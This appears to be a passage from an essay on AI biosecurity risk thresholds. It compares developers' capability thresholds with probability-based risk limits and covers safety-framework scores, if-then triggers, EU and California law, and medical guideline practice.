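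A regulator could use Righetti's estimates to turn a limit on risk into a capability threshold. Suppose the regulator decides that no AI model may add more than 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic that kills over 10,000 people. Righetti estimated that an AI would add 0.85 points if it raised science graduates' success rate at the laboratory work from 1% to 11% and also helped other people. If the added risk were proportional to the increase in the graduates' success rate, it would reach the limit when that rate rose from 1% to about 2%, and this increase would be the capability threshold.

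This calculation is crude because Righetti's scenario changes several things at once, but it exposes a practical problem. A trial would need more than 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1% to 2%, but the laboratory trial with novices had only 153 in total. A developer would have to rely on easier measurements, such as test scores, and set the threshold lower to allow for error.

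Under this proposal, the regulator considers benefits when choosing the limit, and can set it higher for a technology that does more good. Koessler and colleagues don't want unreliable estimates to decide everything, so they suggest that a company could have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, when an estimate is above the limit. Some industries use two limits. Risk above the higher one is unacceptable. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

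### Arguments for and against risk thresholds

A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, whereas a developer can set a capability threshold for an ability that turns out not to matter. A risk threshold also lets people compare dangers. If a company accepts one chance in 10,000 of a thousand deaths from a cyberattack, it should have to explain why it accepts a higher chance of the same number of deaths from a virus. Koessler and colleagues add that a risk threshold makes it harder to commission a risk estimate and then ignore it. The threshold also leaves companies free to find cheaper ways of meeting the limit.

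They also argue that a limit set in advance stops a company from deciding, once it has a model ready to sell, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. But if the company can't move the limit, it will be tempted to lower its estimate of the risk instead.

For example, suppose the limit is 0.1% a year and an honest estimate, found by multiplying the figures for five steps, is 0.12%. If the analysts lower each figure by just 4%, the estimate falls to about 0.098%, and the company can release the model. Nobody could prove that any of the five figures was wrong, since experts already disagree about such figures by far more than 4%. This is value-induced bias again, but here it comes from the company's interests and lowers the estimate.

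Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors. A company could also have a different assessor estimate each step, so that nobody estimates the whole risk. That would make it harder for an assessor to steer the total towards a particular answer, though the assessors would still know that the company prefers low numbers. The pressure to give low estimates should also be weaker when the estimate is used to set a capability threshold, because it then affects any particular release less directly.

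Estimation would be difficult even if everyone were honest, because no one has all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on who might attempt an attack. Companies also have to decide what to compare a new model with. If each company counts its competitors' models as part of the existing risk, each can claim that its own model adds very little risk, even when the models together add a lot.

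Choosing the acceptable level of risk is also difficult. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, but those limits vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. Some regulators are especially strict about large accidents. A Dutch nuclear rule requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. If that rule were extended to an epidemic with 2.5 million deaths, Righetti's central estimate, the limit would be about one in 6 quadrillion a year, which is too low for any developer to show that its model meets it.

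Koessler and colleagues therefore think a proper cost-benefit analysis may be necessary for AI. They want regulators to set the threshold if possible, because people outside the company would suffer most of the harm from its mistakes.

### What developers' frameworks contain

Developers describe their thresholds in safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

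None of the 12 developers stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Some put numbers on severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and xAI uses more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage. But neither says how likely such an outcome would have to be before it was unacceptable. None of the companies described how it had chosen its tolerance for risk, and almost none had sought outside advice or public opinion on it.

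Most of the capability thresholds were also vague. Many frameworks refer to "meaningful uplift" without defining how much uplift is meaningful. No developer set a numerical target for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of attempts that could get past them. In terms of the earlier formula, these frameworks leave out p and e and give only a minimum for L.

Vague thresholds are also easy to change. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI removed specific capability thresholds when it finalised its framework in August 2025. Grok 4, released in July, already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. In the frameworks they assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic also reserved the right to take competitors into account. Anthropic wrote that if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". This could be rational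 for one company, since attackers would switch models, but it lets the least careful developer influence the others' standards.

The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, not how safe their models are. A careful company that publishes little would score badly. The researchers acknowledge that their standard is aspirational. They work at SaferAI, which helped the Abu Dhabi company G42 write the framework that came third. They also scored a version of Anthropic's policy older than the one in force since February 2026. None of this affects the finding that none of the frameworks specified an acceptable probability.

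### Triggers and warning levels

Regulators can plan without agreeing on a probability. In a 2025 report, the US National Academies advised the Defense Department and the federal AI Safety Institute to develop an "if-then" strategy. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) reproduces the recommendation. Under this strategy, if researchers assemble certain data about viruses, the agencies would check whether AI models gain the ability to design more dangerous viruses. If a model does, the agencies would look for signs that someone is using that ability and assess the risk of a weapon.

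This resembles the triggers that Neustadt and Fineberg recommended after the swine flu programme, except that theirs would have started vaccination and these mostly start more monitoring. In medical terms, the agencies would be deciding when to test rather than when to treat. A false alarm would therefore do little harm, and useful research could continue. But if the last check finds a real danger, officials still need a way to decide which restrictions would do more good than harm.

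Another proposal concerns the gap between thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2. Nobody can ethically test whether a model would enable someone to complete a weapon, so developers measure parts of the process. A developer needs evidence about nearly all of those parts to conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, but can point to a single missing part to conclude that it hasn't. Even honest evaluators may therefore lean towards "not crossed" as evidence of danger accumulates.

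Intermediate warning levels would tie safeguards to results that developers can measure, such as how quickly novices finish a task in an uplift trial or how often a person has to correct the model. Developers would choose the levels and the responses before seeing the results. A company in Anthropic's position in June 2026 would then have had a rule for a model that was well past CB-1 but not clearly at CB-2. However, progress on one step of an attack may hardly change the risk if another step still stops most attackers. Developers could use a risk model like Righetti's to choose which steps should have a warning level, so this proposal works better alongside Koessler and colleagues' than in place of it.

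### What the law requires

The European Union and California both require large developers to have frameworks. As Koessler and colleagues note, the EU AI Act calls for measures proportionate to the risks of the most powerful general-purpose models, taking account of "severity and probability". Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. California's law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models used only internally. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with both sets of rules.

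Neither set of rules gives a number for the acceptable risk of a biological attack. The developer proposes how much risk is acceptable, and the authorities can examine its written proposal. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a developer has promised only to "consider" a safeguard, a violation is hard to prove, so the law may encourage vague commitments. The fine is also small, since a developer that saved $50 million by leaving out a promised safeguard would still keep at least $49 million after paying it once.

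### How medical guidelines differ

The threshold in the 2026 statin guideline is also open to reasonable dispute, but the guideline states the assumptions behind it. A doctor who disagrees with counting a case of diabetes as equal to a heart attack can change that assumption and recalculate the threshold.

Nobody can separate the probability from the decision in thresholds such as "High" or CB-1. A biologist whose work a filter has blocked can't tell whether the developer thinks attacks are likely, thinks her lost time matters little, or never weighed one against the other. The developer that sets the threshold also built the model, ran most of the tests and profits from the release, whereas in medicine the company that makes a statin doesn't write the guideline that recommends it.

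Developers have good reason to keep some of their biological test results secret, since the details could help an attacker. But they could publish, without describing any biology, their assumed probability of an attack, the share of attacks they expect a safeguard to prevent, and the burden they think the safeguard places on researchers.
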